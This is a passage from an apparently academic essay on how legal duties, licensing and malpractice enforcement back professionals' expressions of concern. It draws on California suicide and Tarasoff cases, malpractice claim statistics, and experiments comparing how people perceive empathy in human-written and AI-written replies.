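If professionals cannot simply vouch for themselves, someone else has to watch them. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, calls these watchers guardians of trust. They include licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors and insurers. Her answer to the question of who guards the guardians is "Trust does." She points out that the guardians are also strangers with expert knowledge and wide discretion, so people have to trust them too, and would have to trust anyone appointed to watch them.

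Most of Shapiro's examples are financial. An accounting firm may get half its revenue from one client, and could ruin itself by reporting honestly on that client's books. Some swindlers reassured investors that an insurance company guaranteed the investment, when the insurer was a shell company that the swindlers often ran themselves. She also regards self-regulation as a built-in conflict of interest. Critics she cites say that professional bodies punish weak and marginal members but may overlook bad practices that are standard in the profession.

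Möllering replies that the regress starts only if people respond to every doubt by adding another control. In his view, trusting means accepting the available assurance at some point. This probably describes patients well, since they don't investigate the nursing regulator before telling a nurse they are in pain, but it doesn't show that they are right to trust without checking further.

Guardians can be useful without being especially trustworthy. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages has a selfish reason to pursue a negligent hospital, and a newspaper can sell copies by exposing a lazy regulator. Shapiro accepts that overlapping controls sometimes catch what one of them misses, but she warns that when institutions depend on each other, one failure can set off many more. Patients are therefore safer with a few guardians who have different interests than with many who all rely on the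 same inspection report.

Goold (2001), in *Trust and the Ethics of Health Care Institutions*, distinguishes what increases trust in a hospital from what justifies it. A publicity campaign can increase trust without justifying it. Properly sterilizing instruments justifies trust, but patients never see it done, so it doesn't make them trust the hospital more. Respectful treatment does both. Like a publicity campaign, displayed concern can increase trust without justifying it when no action follows.

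Goold also holds that an institution acquires duties of this kind only by accepting power over something. A man who drops a bag of money on the floor of a bank and leaves has not created a trust relationship, even if he says he trusts the bank. But a hospital that accepts control of a patient's private information must keep it confidential, even if the patient never asks it to.

This is close to Hawley's idea of commitment, but Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was skeptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, the man can trust the nurse but perhaps not the hospital. The hospital can still owe him a duty and pay him damages, which is all that backing requires. It is even less clear whether an AI system can have a commitment.

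### How a sanction can make cheap words informative

A practitioner can easily say "I will follow this up" without intending to do it. The promise can still be worth relying on if the practitioner could be sanctioned for breaking it.

Consider a practitioner who cares only about her own costs. Following up costs her *c* in time and trouble. If she doesn't do it, there is a chance *q* that someone will detect the failure and punish her, and the penalty will cost her *L*. On average, then, neglecting the patient costs her *q* × *L*. She will follow up if

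*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 100 practitioners all say, "I will follow this up." Sixty would do so anyway, out of care or habit. The other 40 will do so only if neglect would cost them more than following up. Suppose also that *c* is $200 and *L* is $50,000.

If *q* is 1%, the expected penalty is $500, and all 100 act. If *q* is 0.2%, the expected penalty is $100, and only the 60 act. The other 40 stop acting when *q* falls below 0.4%, the point where the expected penalty equals the cost of following up.

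Since all 100 practitioners say the same thing in both situations, a patient can't use their words to pick out those who care. But what he can expect to happen after hearing those words depends on *q*. When *q* is 1%, he can leave the follow-up to the practitioner. When it is 0.2%, there is a 40% chance that nothing will happen, so he would be wise to chase the result himself. His beliefs about *q* don't change his risk.

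The higher threat of a sanction would make the 40 act even if they said nothing, but the patient still learns from their words that there is something to follow up and who is going to do it. Saying it may also raise *q*, since a promise in front of a witness makes a later failure easier to prove.

The model is crude. Practitioners respond to what they believe *q* to be, which may be far from the measured rates of claims and discipline, and some fear a public hearing much more than a fine. Insurance also changes the calculation. If an insurer pays 90% of the $50,000, the practitioner pays only $5,000, so at a *q* of 1% her expected penalty falls to $50, and the 40 stop acting. Shapiro reports that some people think insurance makes professionals careless, while others point out that insurers inspect their customers, set standards for them and leave them to pay part of each loss.

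Sanctions also work only where someone can detect the failure. If the nurse doesn't call the doctor, an inquest may find the gap in the notes, but probably nobody will find out if she never asks whether the man wants to see his daughter before an operation. When *q* is close to zero, even a very large penalty has little effect, so patients depend on practitioners like the 60 for this kind of attention.

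### Professional norms and licensing

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why patients can't simply shop around for a practitioner who will act. They can't test treatment before having it, and serious illness is too rare for most people to learn from experience. The doctor also knows much more about what the treatment is likely to do, and a patient who knew enough to judge the value of the doctor's knowledge would already have it.

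Arrow proposed that when markets fail in this way, other institutions tend to develop to fill the gap. One is the norm that doctors, unlike salesmen, should act out of concern for the patient's welfare. Their advice about further treatment is supposed to be independent of their own interests, and when Arrow was writing they hardly advertised or competed openly on price. He saw a similar suspicion of profit in the fact that for-profit hospitals had only about 3% of beds in 1958.

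Arrow, who acknowledged a debt to Parsons, was describing a standard of behavior. A doctor who feels nothing for her patients can meet it by never recommending an operation they don't need. In the invented example, a strong professional norm would increase the number who follow up anyway, perhaps from 60 to 90, and leave the rest to sanctions. Arrow conceded that the ethical pressure on doctors was weaker in practice than in theory. It may also have been weakening. The economist James C. Robinson, in a passage reproduced by the Cato Institute, says that Arrow described this view of professionalism just before a massive and largely successful attack on it.

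Licensing is a more formal response to unequal information. Suppose half of practitioners give care that costs them $90 and is worth $120 to a patient, while the other half give care that costs them $20 and is worth $40. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $80. That doesn't cover the good practitioners' costs, so they leave, and only the care worth $40 remains. A license that kept out the bad practitioners would let the good ones stay.

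Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, shows that this kind of decline is general in markets where buyers know less than sellers. He finds that minimum standards make people better off in several cases, but that a profession that sets its own standards will probably set them too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, also finds that the decline is general, but shows that under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, licensing is not always desirable.

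According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. Under certification, anyone can practice but only people who meet the standard can use the title, so patients can still choose someone cheaper without it. That choice is less attractive for a patient too ill to compare practitioners.

A license restricts who can practice, and it also acts as a deterrent because its holder can lose it. Arrow noted that licensing restricts the supply of doctors and so raises the cost of care. If it also raises doctors' earnings, losing the license hurts more, which increases *L*. Patients then pay higher prices for a stronger deterrent. A competent practitioner among the 40 will pass the entrance exam, so only the threat of losing her license later gives her a reason to follow up.

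### When accountability does damage

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that heavy accountability can damage the trustworthiness it is meant to secure. Shapiro's work suggests some ways this could happen. Greater liability encourages professionals to protect themselves, for example by ordering unnecessary tests or surgery. Rules that limit their discretion prevent some abuses but also restrict the judgment people seek from an expert.

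The same kind of threat that gets an uncaring nurse to call a doctor can also get a frightened doctor to order unnecessary tests, partly because the condition *q* × *L* > *c* doesn't include the benefit to the patient. Suppose ordering a scan costs a doctor $20 worth of her time, and skipping it carries a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $50, so a self-interested doctor orders the scan even if it won't help the patient.

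Accountability might also change the 60 who would follow up anyway. Suppose years of audits lead half of them to do only what the auditors check. While *q* is 1%, all 100 still follow up, but where nobody can detect a failure, only 30 now do, down from 60. The harm would fall on the patients who depend most on professionals' own commitment, and it would not show up in the audit results. Whether audits have this effect is an empirical question.

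The best reply is that professionals can be answerable for serious failures without constant supervision. Goold argues that regulation and monitoring can strengthen trust, because they deter bad behavior and give people reason to expect better, but she also thinks that more trust can reduce the need for further monitoring. In the model, a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty deters neglect as much as a 50% chance of a $1,000 penalty, because the expected penalty is $500 in both cases. Catching half of all failures would take continual checking, but a working complaints system might be enough to catch one in a hundred. That system would stay in the background most of the time, much as Bachmann and Inkpen think the law should.

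Rare but heavy penalties have drawbacks too, because they fall on a few unlucky people and may frighten the rest into ordering more scans. The law can reduce this problem by penalizing practitioners for falling below the standard of care, not simply because a patient did badly. A doctor who skips a useless scan then has little to fear, as long as courts and regulators can recognize that it was useless.

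## Duties that require protective action, and how well they are enforced

Suppose a man in California tells his licensed counselor on a Thursday that he has been saving up sleeping pills and plans to take them on Saturday, after his sister, who has been staying with him, flies home. The counselor says, "I'm really worried about you," and he takes this to mean that she will do something. According to premise 2, his inference is reasonable because enforceable duties make her likely to act. Whether it is reasonable depends on what those duties are and what happens to counselors who neglect them.

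### What the counselor has to do

The counselor has to find out how much danger he is in. She asks whether he has tried before, how many pills he has, how much he is drinking and what has stopped him so far. If she thinks he can go home, they write a safety plan together, which lists the signs that a crisis is coming, things he can do about it and people he can call. The plan should also deal with the pills, perhaps by having his sister take them away. If he needs more than she can offer, she has to refer him to a psychiatrist or try to get him into a hospital. She writes down what he told her, what she decided and why. Then she contacts him again before Saturday.

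Most of these steps come from negligence law, which doesn't list them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal accepted that a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide has a duty to take preventive measures, but it left expert witnesses to say which measures. *Working with Suicidal Clients*, a set of training slides for therapists, uses the case to show what the law generally expects of a therapist, although the defendant was a psychiatrist.

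| Step | Main source of the duty | Who can penalize an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Standard of care | A civil court if harm follows; the licensing board |
| Agree on a safety plan | Standard of care | A civil court if harm follows; the licensing board |
| Refer him or seek admission | Standard of care; professional rules against working beyond one's competence | A civil court if harm follows; the licensing board |
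| Keep a record | Licensing law | The licensing board, even if he comes to no harm |
| Follow up | Standard of care; the rule against abandoning a client | A civil court if harm follows; the licensing board |

An employer could also dismiss her for any of these omissions.

Courts and licensing boards address different failures. To win a lawsuit, the man or his family would have to prove that the counselor's carelessness caused him harm. If she did nothing and he changed his mind on Friday, nobody could sue her successfully. California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counselors, could still discipline her, but only if it heard about the omission. The client is best placed to complain, but may not know what she should have done.

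The counselor probably can't detain him herself. California law gives that power to police officers and certain county-designated professionals, so her duty is to seek admission, and someone else decides. If she refers him, she also has to pass on what she knows. *Don't Fumble The Information*, an article from the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT), describes a psychiatrist, Dr. Allen, who did not tell a patient's next doctor about her past suicide attempts and current risk. A jury found him negligent, and the appeal court agreed that he'd had a duty to tell the doctor.

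A doctor in the counselor's position could do more to protect the man, and so could fail in more ways. She could change his prescription, limit how many pills he gets at a time and perhaps admit him, and a court could ask whether a competent doctor would have done so. A nurse on a psychiatric ward more often carries out a plan that others have made, by watching the patient and raising the alarm. The California Court of Appeal's *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998) recounts an earlier case in which hospital staff found a suicidal woman piling up furniture to reach an open third-story window. Her doctor had ordered round-the-clock surveillance, but the next day she piled up the furniture again and jumped. Her family sued the hospital, as is usual in cases involving nurses, because an employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence and has more money.

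### How the standard of care works

The standard of care requires the counselor to be competent, not to keep the man alive. She meets it if she assesses him properly and reasonably concludes that he can go home, even if she turns out to be wrong.

*Kockelman v. Segal* shows how hard it can be to say what the standard requires. William Kockelman had been depressed for most of his life. Jonathan Segal, a psychiatrist, treated him for 17 months, adjusted his medication many times and discussed electroconvulsive therapy with him. In September 1993, three days after their last appointment, Kockelman died of an overdose of desipramine, an antidepressant that Segal had told him to stop taking a month earlier.

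A court would want to hear from expert witnesses about what competent psychiatrists do before deciding whether Segal should have asked about leftover pills, even if a layperson might think it obvious that he should have. The trial judge did not reach that question because he accepted the defense's argument that psychiatrists owe no such duty to patients outside a hospital. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument, calling it almost self-evident that doctors must use reasonable care with all their patients in diagnosing suicidal intent. It did not decide whether Segal had been careless.

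Since the standard comes largely from what competent practitioners do, the law can't require much more than the profession already expects of its members. *Malpractice Liability in a Patient's Suicide*, a 1980 article, offered psychiatrists twelve questions for spotting high risk but concluded that there were no fixed legal standards for the care of suicidal patients. The man with the pills is therefore entitled to ordinary competence, which is worth having but is less than he might hope for when he hears that his counselor is worried.

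### Leaving a client, and telling other people

The rule against abandonment bars professionals from simply dropping a client. A counselor may end treatment, for example because she can't help or is moving away, but she has to give the client reasonable notice and help him find someone else. If she told the man on Thursday that his case was too much for her and that she would not see him again, she would probably break the rule. She could probably end treatment without breaking it if she arranged for a psychiatrist to see him that evening and called to check that he had gone.

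The rule protects only people a professional has already accepted, so a counselor in private practice can ask a new caller about suicide attempts and then say she has no openings.

She must also normally keep what he tells her secret. California's evidence code makes an exception when a therapist reasonably believes that a patient is a danger to himself or others and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. The exception allows her to call an ambulance or the police. The parents in *Bellah v. Greenson* raised the separate question of whether a therapist must tell the patient's family.

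Their daughter Tammy died of an overdose in 1973 while they were spending the academic year in New Jersey. Her psychiatrist had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide, and they said he never told them. The California Court of Appeal held that he had no duty to tell them, because patients who expect disclosure may avoid treatment or hold things back. The parents also lost because they had sued too late. So the counselor may be free to call the man's sister if that is necessary to prevent his death, but California law doesn't require that particular call.

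### The relationship creates the duty

The counselor's duties began when she accepted the man as a client. She would have the same duties if she had said nothing kind to him on Thursday, and a friend who said what she said would have none of them.

A lawsuit against a Los Angeles church, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, shows how much this matters. According to the Supreme Court of California's 1988 opinion, 24-year-old Kenneth Nally took an overdose in March 1979. Two of his pastors visited him in the hospital, and he told each of them that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They assumed the staff knew about his state of mind and told no one. After he left the hospital, one of the pastors took him into his home, encouraged him to keep his psychiatric appointments and arranged for another doctor to see him. Nally shot himself about two weeks later, after he had moved out.

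Nally's parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a mental health professional. The Supreme Court of California held that counselors who are not licensed therapists have no general duty to refer people, and that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent harm. The judges worried that a duty to refer might stifle unpaid and religious counseling. They also noted that several doctors had examined Nally and that his parents had rejected psychiatric hospitalization.

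The pastors plainly showed concern and probably felt it, and they took a good deal of protective action. But this ruling suggests that Nally's parents would have had no negligence claim even if the pastors had only offered a prayer and sent him away.

This weakens premise 2 if the premise means that professionals' kind words create duties. Kind words don't create duties, so a person can rely on them only if he is right about the relationship. Someone who confides in a sympathetic "life coach" may think he has a therapist's protection when he has only a friend's. But premise 2 requires only a weaker link between words and duties. When a nurse or licensed counselor expresses concern to someone they are treating, they normally already have a duty to that person, who can usually tell that he is being treated.

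A professional's expressions of concern can also be used as evidence. Negligence cases often depend on what the professional knew, and a counselor who has told a client she is worried will find it hard to claim later that she saw no danger. Claims of competence may also help create a duty. In a separate opinion in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Justice Kaufman read the majority as suggesting that an unlicensed counselor who claims to be competent to treat suicidal people owes them a duty of care. He thought the pastors had made such claims, though he agreed that the church should win.

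### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

If the man had threatened to kill his ex-wife instead of himself, his counselor would have a further duty under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she got back from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore consulted two colleagues, decided that Poddar needed to be in a mental hospital and asked the campus police for help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered staff to destroy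 Moore's notes and not to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents before Poddar killed her on October 27.

Her parents sued, and this account comes from their complaint. No trial had yet established the facts, so the Supreme Court of California decided only that they could bring a case. It held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim or someone who would tell them, notifying the police or taking other steps. State law protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar, but not for failing to warn. The police had no such duty because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

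The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority replied that therapists need only show reasonable skill, and that the lives saved justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, because Moore had predicted the killing. But he rejected liability for failing to predict violence, since he doubted that the profession had any standards for predicting it. His objection seems strong, because a standard of care can't be of much use where competent practitioners are mostly guessing.

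Moore tried to protect her. If the complaint was accurate, he failed partly because his superior overruled him, so a duty that bound only the therapist would have been less useful than one that also bound his superiors and the university. The court let the parents proceed against all of them.

In a 1974 decision, the court had called this a duty to warn. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* reports that one scholar who compared the two decisions doubted whether the broader wording changed much in practice.

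American states differ widely on whether therapists must act on a patient's threat, and there is no general federal duty. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* reported that 13 states had still not settled the question about 25 years after the ruling. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) found that most states had some form of mandatory duty, eleven allowed therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and five had no statute or case on the subject. Arizona's mandatory law applies only if a patient explicitly threatens an identifiable victim with imminent serious harm or death and seems able and willing to carry out the threat. Texas law allows therapists to report a threat but doesn't require it.

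Washington has extended the duty to protect furthest. *When Liability and Ethics Diverge* (Appel, 2019) describes a case in which a psychiatric patient killed his former fiancée and her son, though he had never threatened them in treatment. In 2016 the state's highest court held that a psychiatrist must take reasonable precautions to protect anyone whom a patient's condition might foreseeably endanger. A psychiatrist who hears the same statement from a patient may therefore be required to act in one state and only permitted to act in another.

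### How often neglect leads to a claim

So the man's counselor has real duties. Whether people enforce them is a question for evidence, and most of it concerns doctors and hospitals.

The best-known figures come from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. Reviewers judged which patients were injured by negligent care. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with malpractice claims from across the state. Only eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim, or 1.53% when weighted to represent the whole state.

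People often quote a different figure from the study, 7.6 negligent injuries in the state for every claim. This makes lawsuits sound more common among negligently injured patients than they were, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose care the reviewers did not consider negligent. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* reports that reviewers found no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. The company sells malpractice insurance, so it has an interest in presenting claims as baseless, but the study also found this mismatch between claims and negligence.

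The 1.53% figure is shaky because it rests on eight people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 3.2%. Reviewers also had to judge negligence from charts, which won't show that a nurse failed to ask a question. The study left out psychiatric hospitals and outpatient counseling. But a later study by David Studdert and colleagues, using 1992 records from Utah and Colorado, similarly found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

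In the previous section's invented example, uncaring practitioners stopped acting when the chance of a penalty fell below 0.4%. The 1.53% figure is the chance of a claim after a negligent injury. If one neglected patient in ten comes to harm, the chance of a claim for each act of neglect is about 0.15%, which is below that threshold.

Failures to act are especially relevant to displayed concern. Leape (1991) reports that the Harvard reviewers attributed 77% of the injuries they classed as "errors of omission" to negligence, compared with 17% of injuries during surgery. The neglect that premise 2 is supposed to prevent is therefore a large part of what goes wrong.

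Claims that people do file get more accurate treatment. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged that 37% involved no medical error. Claimants received nothing in 72% of those cases, and received compensation in 73% of the cases where an error had injured the patient. Administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. The reviewers were judging in hindsight, and the claims came from areas such as surgery and childbirth, not psychiatry. Still, the study suggests that the system separates good claims from bad ones tolerably well. Its larger failure is that most patients injured by negligence never file a claim.

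### Whether lawsuits improve care

Even rare lawsuits could make professionals careful if the fear of being sued is strong enough. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues, covers 37 studies of whether greater liability leads to better care, most of which found no association. Of 20 studies that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one.

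Most of these studies compare places or periods with more and less liability, often before and after a state capped damages. A cap changes how much insurers pay, but doctors can still face the time and humiliation of a lawsuit. So the review is good evidence that slightly more liability has little effect, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without any liability.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber came closer to that comparison in *Defensive Medicine*, published in 2019. Active-duty American service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, though their families could. The researchers used this difference, along with hospital closures that moved patients to civilian care, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. Immunity seemed to reduce spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. But the military doctors still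 answered to licensing boards and commanding officers, and measures such as death rates might miss much of what careless doctors fail to do. The result is evidence against the view that lawsuits keep doctors careful, but the study did not test the other kinds of accountability.

### When a duty drives patients away

Liability can also do harm. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, compared suicide rates in all fifty states from 1981 to 2013 as states changed their liability rules. Suicides rose by 9.3% where courts could hold psychiatrists, but not other doctors, liable for a patient's suicide. Holding other doctors liable was associated with a 10.7% fall. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists can avoid high-risk patients, while other doctors can't easily do so and give better care instead.

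This would be alarming if it were right, and Appel says private psychiatrists in New York City similarly screen out suicidal patients. But Dillbary and colleagues infer the mechanism from state totals and did not observe psychiatrists turning anyone away. The states that changed their rules may also have differed in other ways. An earlier abstract of their paper put the increase at 12.8%, which suggests the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

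The duty to protect may have a similar problem. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with a 5% rise in homicides, or about 0.4 more per 100,000 people. He compared homicide rates in each state before and after it adopted a law, adjusting for national trends and factors such as unemployment and policing. Laws that only permitted a warning had no clear effect. Edwards suggests that patients who know about the duty may hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients.

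Edwards checked the result in several ways in the dissertation where it first appeared. Laws made by courts and laws passed by legislatures had similar effects, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply reacting to rising crime. He also found almost no link between the laws and car theft, larceny or robbery, as one would expect if the laws affected crime through therapy.

Even so, 5% seems too large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar and the laws affected only killings by these people, those killings would have to rise by about half. The laws may also affect a larger group by keeping people out of treatment, but a smaller true effect is easier to believe. Economists have since shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when states adopt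 laws in different years and the effects change over time. Edwards's estimates were mostly smaller in the first two years after a law than later, though the difference could be due to chance. Researchers should redo the analysis with newer methods before a legislature relies on it.

If psychiatrists turn away suicidal callers, a patient they have already accepted can still reasonably rely on them. The people harmed are those who never get an appointment. Concealment is a more direct problem for premise 2. The man with the pills might say nothing about Saturday because he believes that his counselor is worried and will act, and he doesn't want to end up in a locked ward. The backing would then undermine the acceptance that premise 2 says it justifies.

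### Licensing boards

A licensing board can end a career, and insurance doesn't protect against that penalty as it does against damages. But boards use this power sparingly. Appel writes that in many places doctors rarely lose their licenses for incompetence, as opposed to deliberate misconduct. He thinks insurers partly make up for this, because a doctor who can't get affordable insurance can't work in most hospitals.

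In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had reported restricting or removing their right to treat patients there. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter discipline, and some of the hospitals' reports may not have justified action against a license. But the doctors' own colleagues had found something seriously wrong, so boards should have found these cases easier than most. A counselor in private practice has no hospital to report her.

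### Whether fear is what keeps professionals careful

The Harvard reviewers found negligent injuries in about 1% of hospital stays. That is a great many people, but if clinicians were careful mainly because they feared lawsuits, one might expect enforcement this weak to produce far more negligence.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that licensing works mostly before anyone breaks a rule. It keeps some people out, trains the rest and gives them an idea of what a good counselor does. Since 2021, California has required applicants for a counselor's license to have at least six hours of training in assessing and responding to suicide risk. A counselor who has practiced asking clients about pills will probably ask without thinking about discipline by the Board of Behavioral Sciences.

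Some evidence suggests that doctors' character shows early. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), by Maxine Papadakis and colleagues, compared 235 doctors whom boards had disciplined with 469 classmates who had clean records. The disciplined doctors were about three times as likely to have behaved unprofessionally as students, for instance by being persistently irresponsible. Schools could use such signs to select better, but these schools had let all 235 graduate, so the study is stronger evidence that selection could help than that it was working. It also provides no evidence about bad doctors whom boards never caught.

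Professional identity is harder to test. De Raeve thought that caring about patients helps to keep nurses careful, and Arrow thought that doctors' norms did some of what markets couldn't. Both ideas are plausible, but clinicians may also be careful because most of them work among colleagues who read their notes, take over their patients and notice when they don't turn up. A nurse who ignored a patient's breathing would have to explain herself to the next shift long before she faced a legal claim. Studies of claims and board actions miss this accountability almost completely, and it may well be stronger than either. The counselor in private practice has less of it, which is a reason to worry more about her than about the nurse.

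Duties can guide people even when nobody is likely to punish them. One survey that Edwards cites found that 86% of psychologists knew about the Tarasoff duty, and that psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients to a hospital involuntarily after the ruling. Few of them can ever have faced such a lawsuit, yet they changed what they did. The survey can't show whether the extra commitments were good for patients. The standard of care probably works in a similar way, because counselors learn it as a description of the job and most of them want to do the job properly.

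Premise 2 needs rewording because it relies on enforcement more than the evidence supports. A better version would say that acceptance is reasonable because selection, training, colleagues and clear duties together make protective action likely, and courts and boards deal with some of the failures. The man with the pills can still reasonably rely on his counselor under that version.

The change also affects the argument's conclusion that an AI system should have a guarantor before people accept its concern. A guarantor who pays after a failure would provide the part of a professional's backing that seems to do the least to prevent failures.

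## Whether people accept professional concern because of accountability

Even if duties, training and colleagues make it reasonable to rely on a professional, patients may rely on one for other reasons. The man on the surgical ward admits to his pain when the nurse says she is worried about him. Premise 2, read as a claim about patients' psychology, implies that he does this because he senses that her duties back up her words. At least four other explanations fit what he does.

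The patient may assume that the nurse's concern is sincere. He may be judging her competence and manner, having watched her take his blood pressure quickly and explain what she was doing. He may be following a habit, since he has told nurses where it hurts since he was a child. Or he may trust the hospital, and so anyone who works there. The kind of news that would make him hold back depends on which explanation is right.

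| Why he accepts her concern | What should make him hold back | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| He senses that she is accountable | Learning that nobody would answer for neglect | Learning that she feels nothing |
| He assumes that she feels it | Learning that she was acting | Learning that he could not sue |
| He judges her competence and manner | Clumsy or careless treatment | Who or what is speaking, if the words and skill are the same |
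| He follows habit | An unfamiliar setting | Facts about her feelings or legal position |
| He trusts the hospital | A scandal at the hospital | A change of nurse |

More than one of these can be true of the same patient. Trust in the hospital also overlaps with accountability, because he may partly be trusting the hospital to supervise its staff.

### What patients' trust consists of

In a 2001 review of research on trust in physicians, the health law scholar Mark Hall and colleagues divided trust into fidelity, competence, honesty and confidentiality, along with a general trust that covers all four. Fidelity means putting the patient's interests first. A patient could expect it because he thinks his doctor cares about him or because he thinks she has to act as if she does, so finding that patients value fidelity doesn't show which explanation is right. Hall's group later developed a questionnaire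 that covers topics such as thoroughness and honesty but not licenses or lawsuits, so its results can't show whether accountability matters to patients.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that trust in clinicians is more directly related to how empathic they seem, how well they communicate and how well they know the patient than to how competent or trustworthy they are. This fits the explanations based on manner and on assumed feeling, but patients may also find a doctor more empathic because they already trust her.

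Trust in a profession can change a great deal while its legal accountability stays much the same. Gallup regularly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of professions. In 2020, during the pandemic, 89% rated nurses highly and 77% did so for doctors. By 2024 the figures had fallen to 76% and 53%, although licensing and malpractice law had hardly changed. But people's opinions of doctors in general don't reliably predict what they do when their own doctor says she is worried.

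### Identical replies with different labels

Experiments can better isolate the cause by keeping the words the same and changing who people believe wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. An AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that another participant was writing theirs. Across the nine studies, people rated replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them.

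*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) reports effect sizes for only one earlier study, where the effect was modest. Labeling a reply as human raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations, and ratings of shared warmth, energy and trust by 0.43. With an effect of 0.34, a random person shown the human label would give a higher empathy rating than a random person shown the AI label about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Zhao repeated the study with a different AI model and 272 participants, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.47. People who thought the reply came from an AI still found it very empathic, rating it about 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 for those who thought it came from a human.

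The difference persisted when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them. It came mainly from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Zhao also found a clear gap on those aspects of empathy. The gap in how well replies showed understanding was smaller and could be due to chance. These results are roughly what one would expect if people care whether concern is felt, since a machine can plausibly understand a problem without caring about it.

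Some participants also suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI to help write the reply. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. Zhao's smaller study did not find a reliable effect of this kind. If the original finding is right, it is a problem for premise 1, because it suggests people wonder where kind words come from and value them less when they doubt the source. But these participants were rating a message from a stranger, and their ratings don't show whether the doubters would have relied on it less.

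Labeling a message as human-written implies that its writer could have felt something, would have made some effort, and might have to answer for what she wrote, so these experiments can't separate the effects of feeling, effort and accountability. But in the study that Zhao repeated, accountability is the least likely of the three to explain the result. The supposed writer was an anonymous participant with no license and no duty to follow up. She might have been embarrassed to seem callous, but nobody could have penalized her. So something other than professional duties must be able to make people prefer human concern.

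In *Empathy as a predictive signal*, Perry argues that empathy is a sign of future commitment. This explanation doesn't easily fit participants' reactions to a stranger they would never meet, unless they were reacting out of habits formed with friends and family.

### How much the wording matters

Labels had a much weaker effect in a later set of experiments. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Half of the 100 texts came from people and half from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers had chosen the ones that sounded most human. Each participant rated five texts, all with the same label, which was correct for some and false for others.

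In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no statistically significant effect on any rating. The second, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of emotional empathy (how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings) by 0.21. It had no significant effect on how well the author seemed to understand the friend or how much the author seemed to want to help.

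Who actually wrote the text mattered more than how it was labelled. In the second experiment, participants rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 0.53 standard deviations higher than that of the human advice, regardless of the label. That supports the explanation based on competence and manner.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Festor and colleagues required stronger evidence than usual before calling a difference significant, and average ratings were lower under the AI label than the human label even in the first experiment. Almost a third of that experiment's participants couldn't correctly recall the label and had to be left out, which suggests that many readers hardly noticed it. Participants were also judging advice to an imaginary friend, whereas people who have just described their own trouble, as Rubin's participants had, probably have more reason to care who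 is replying.

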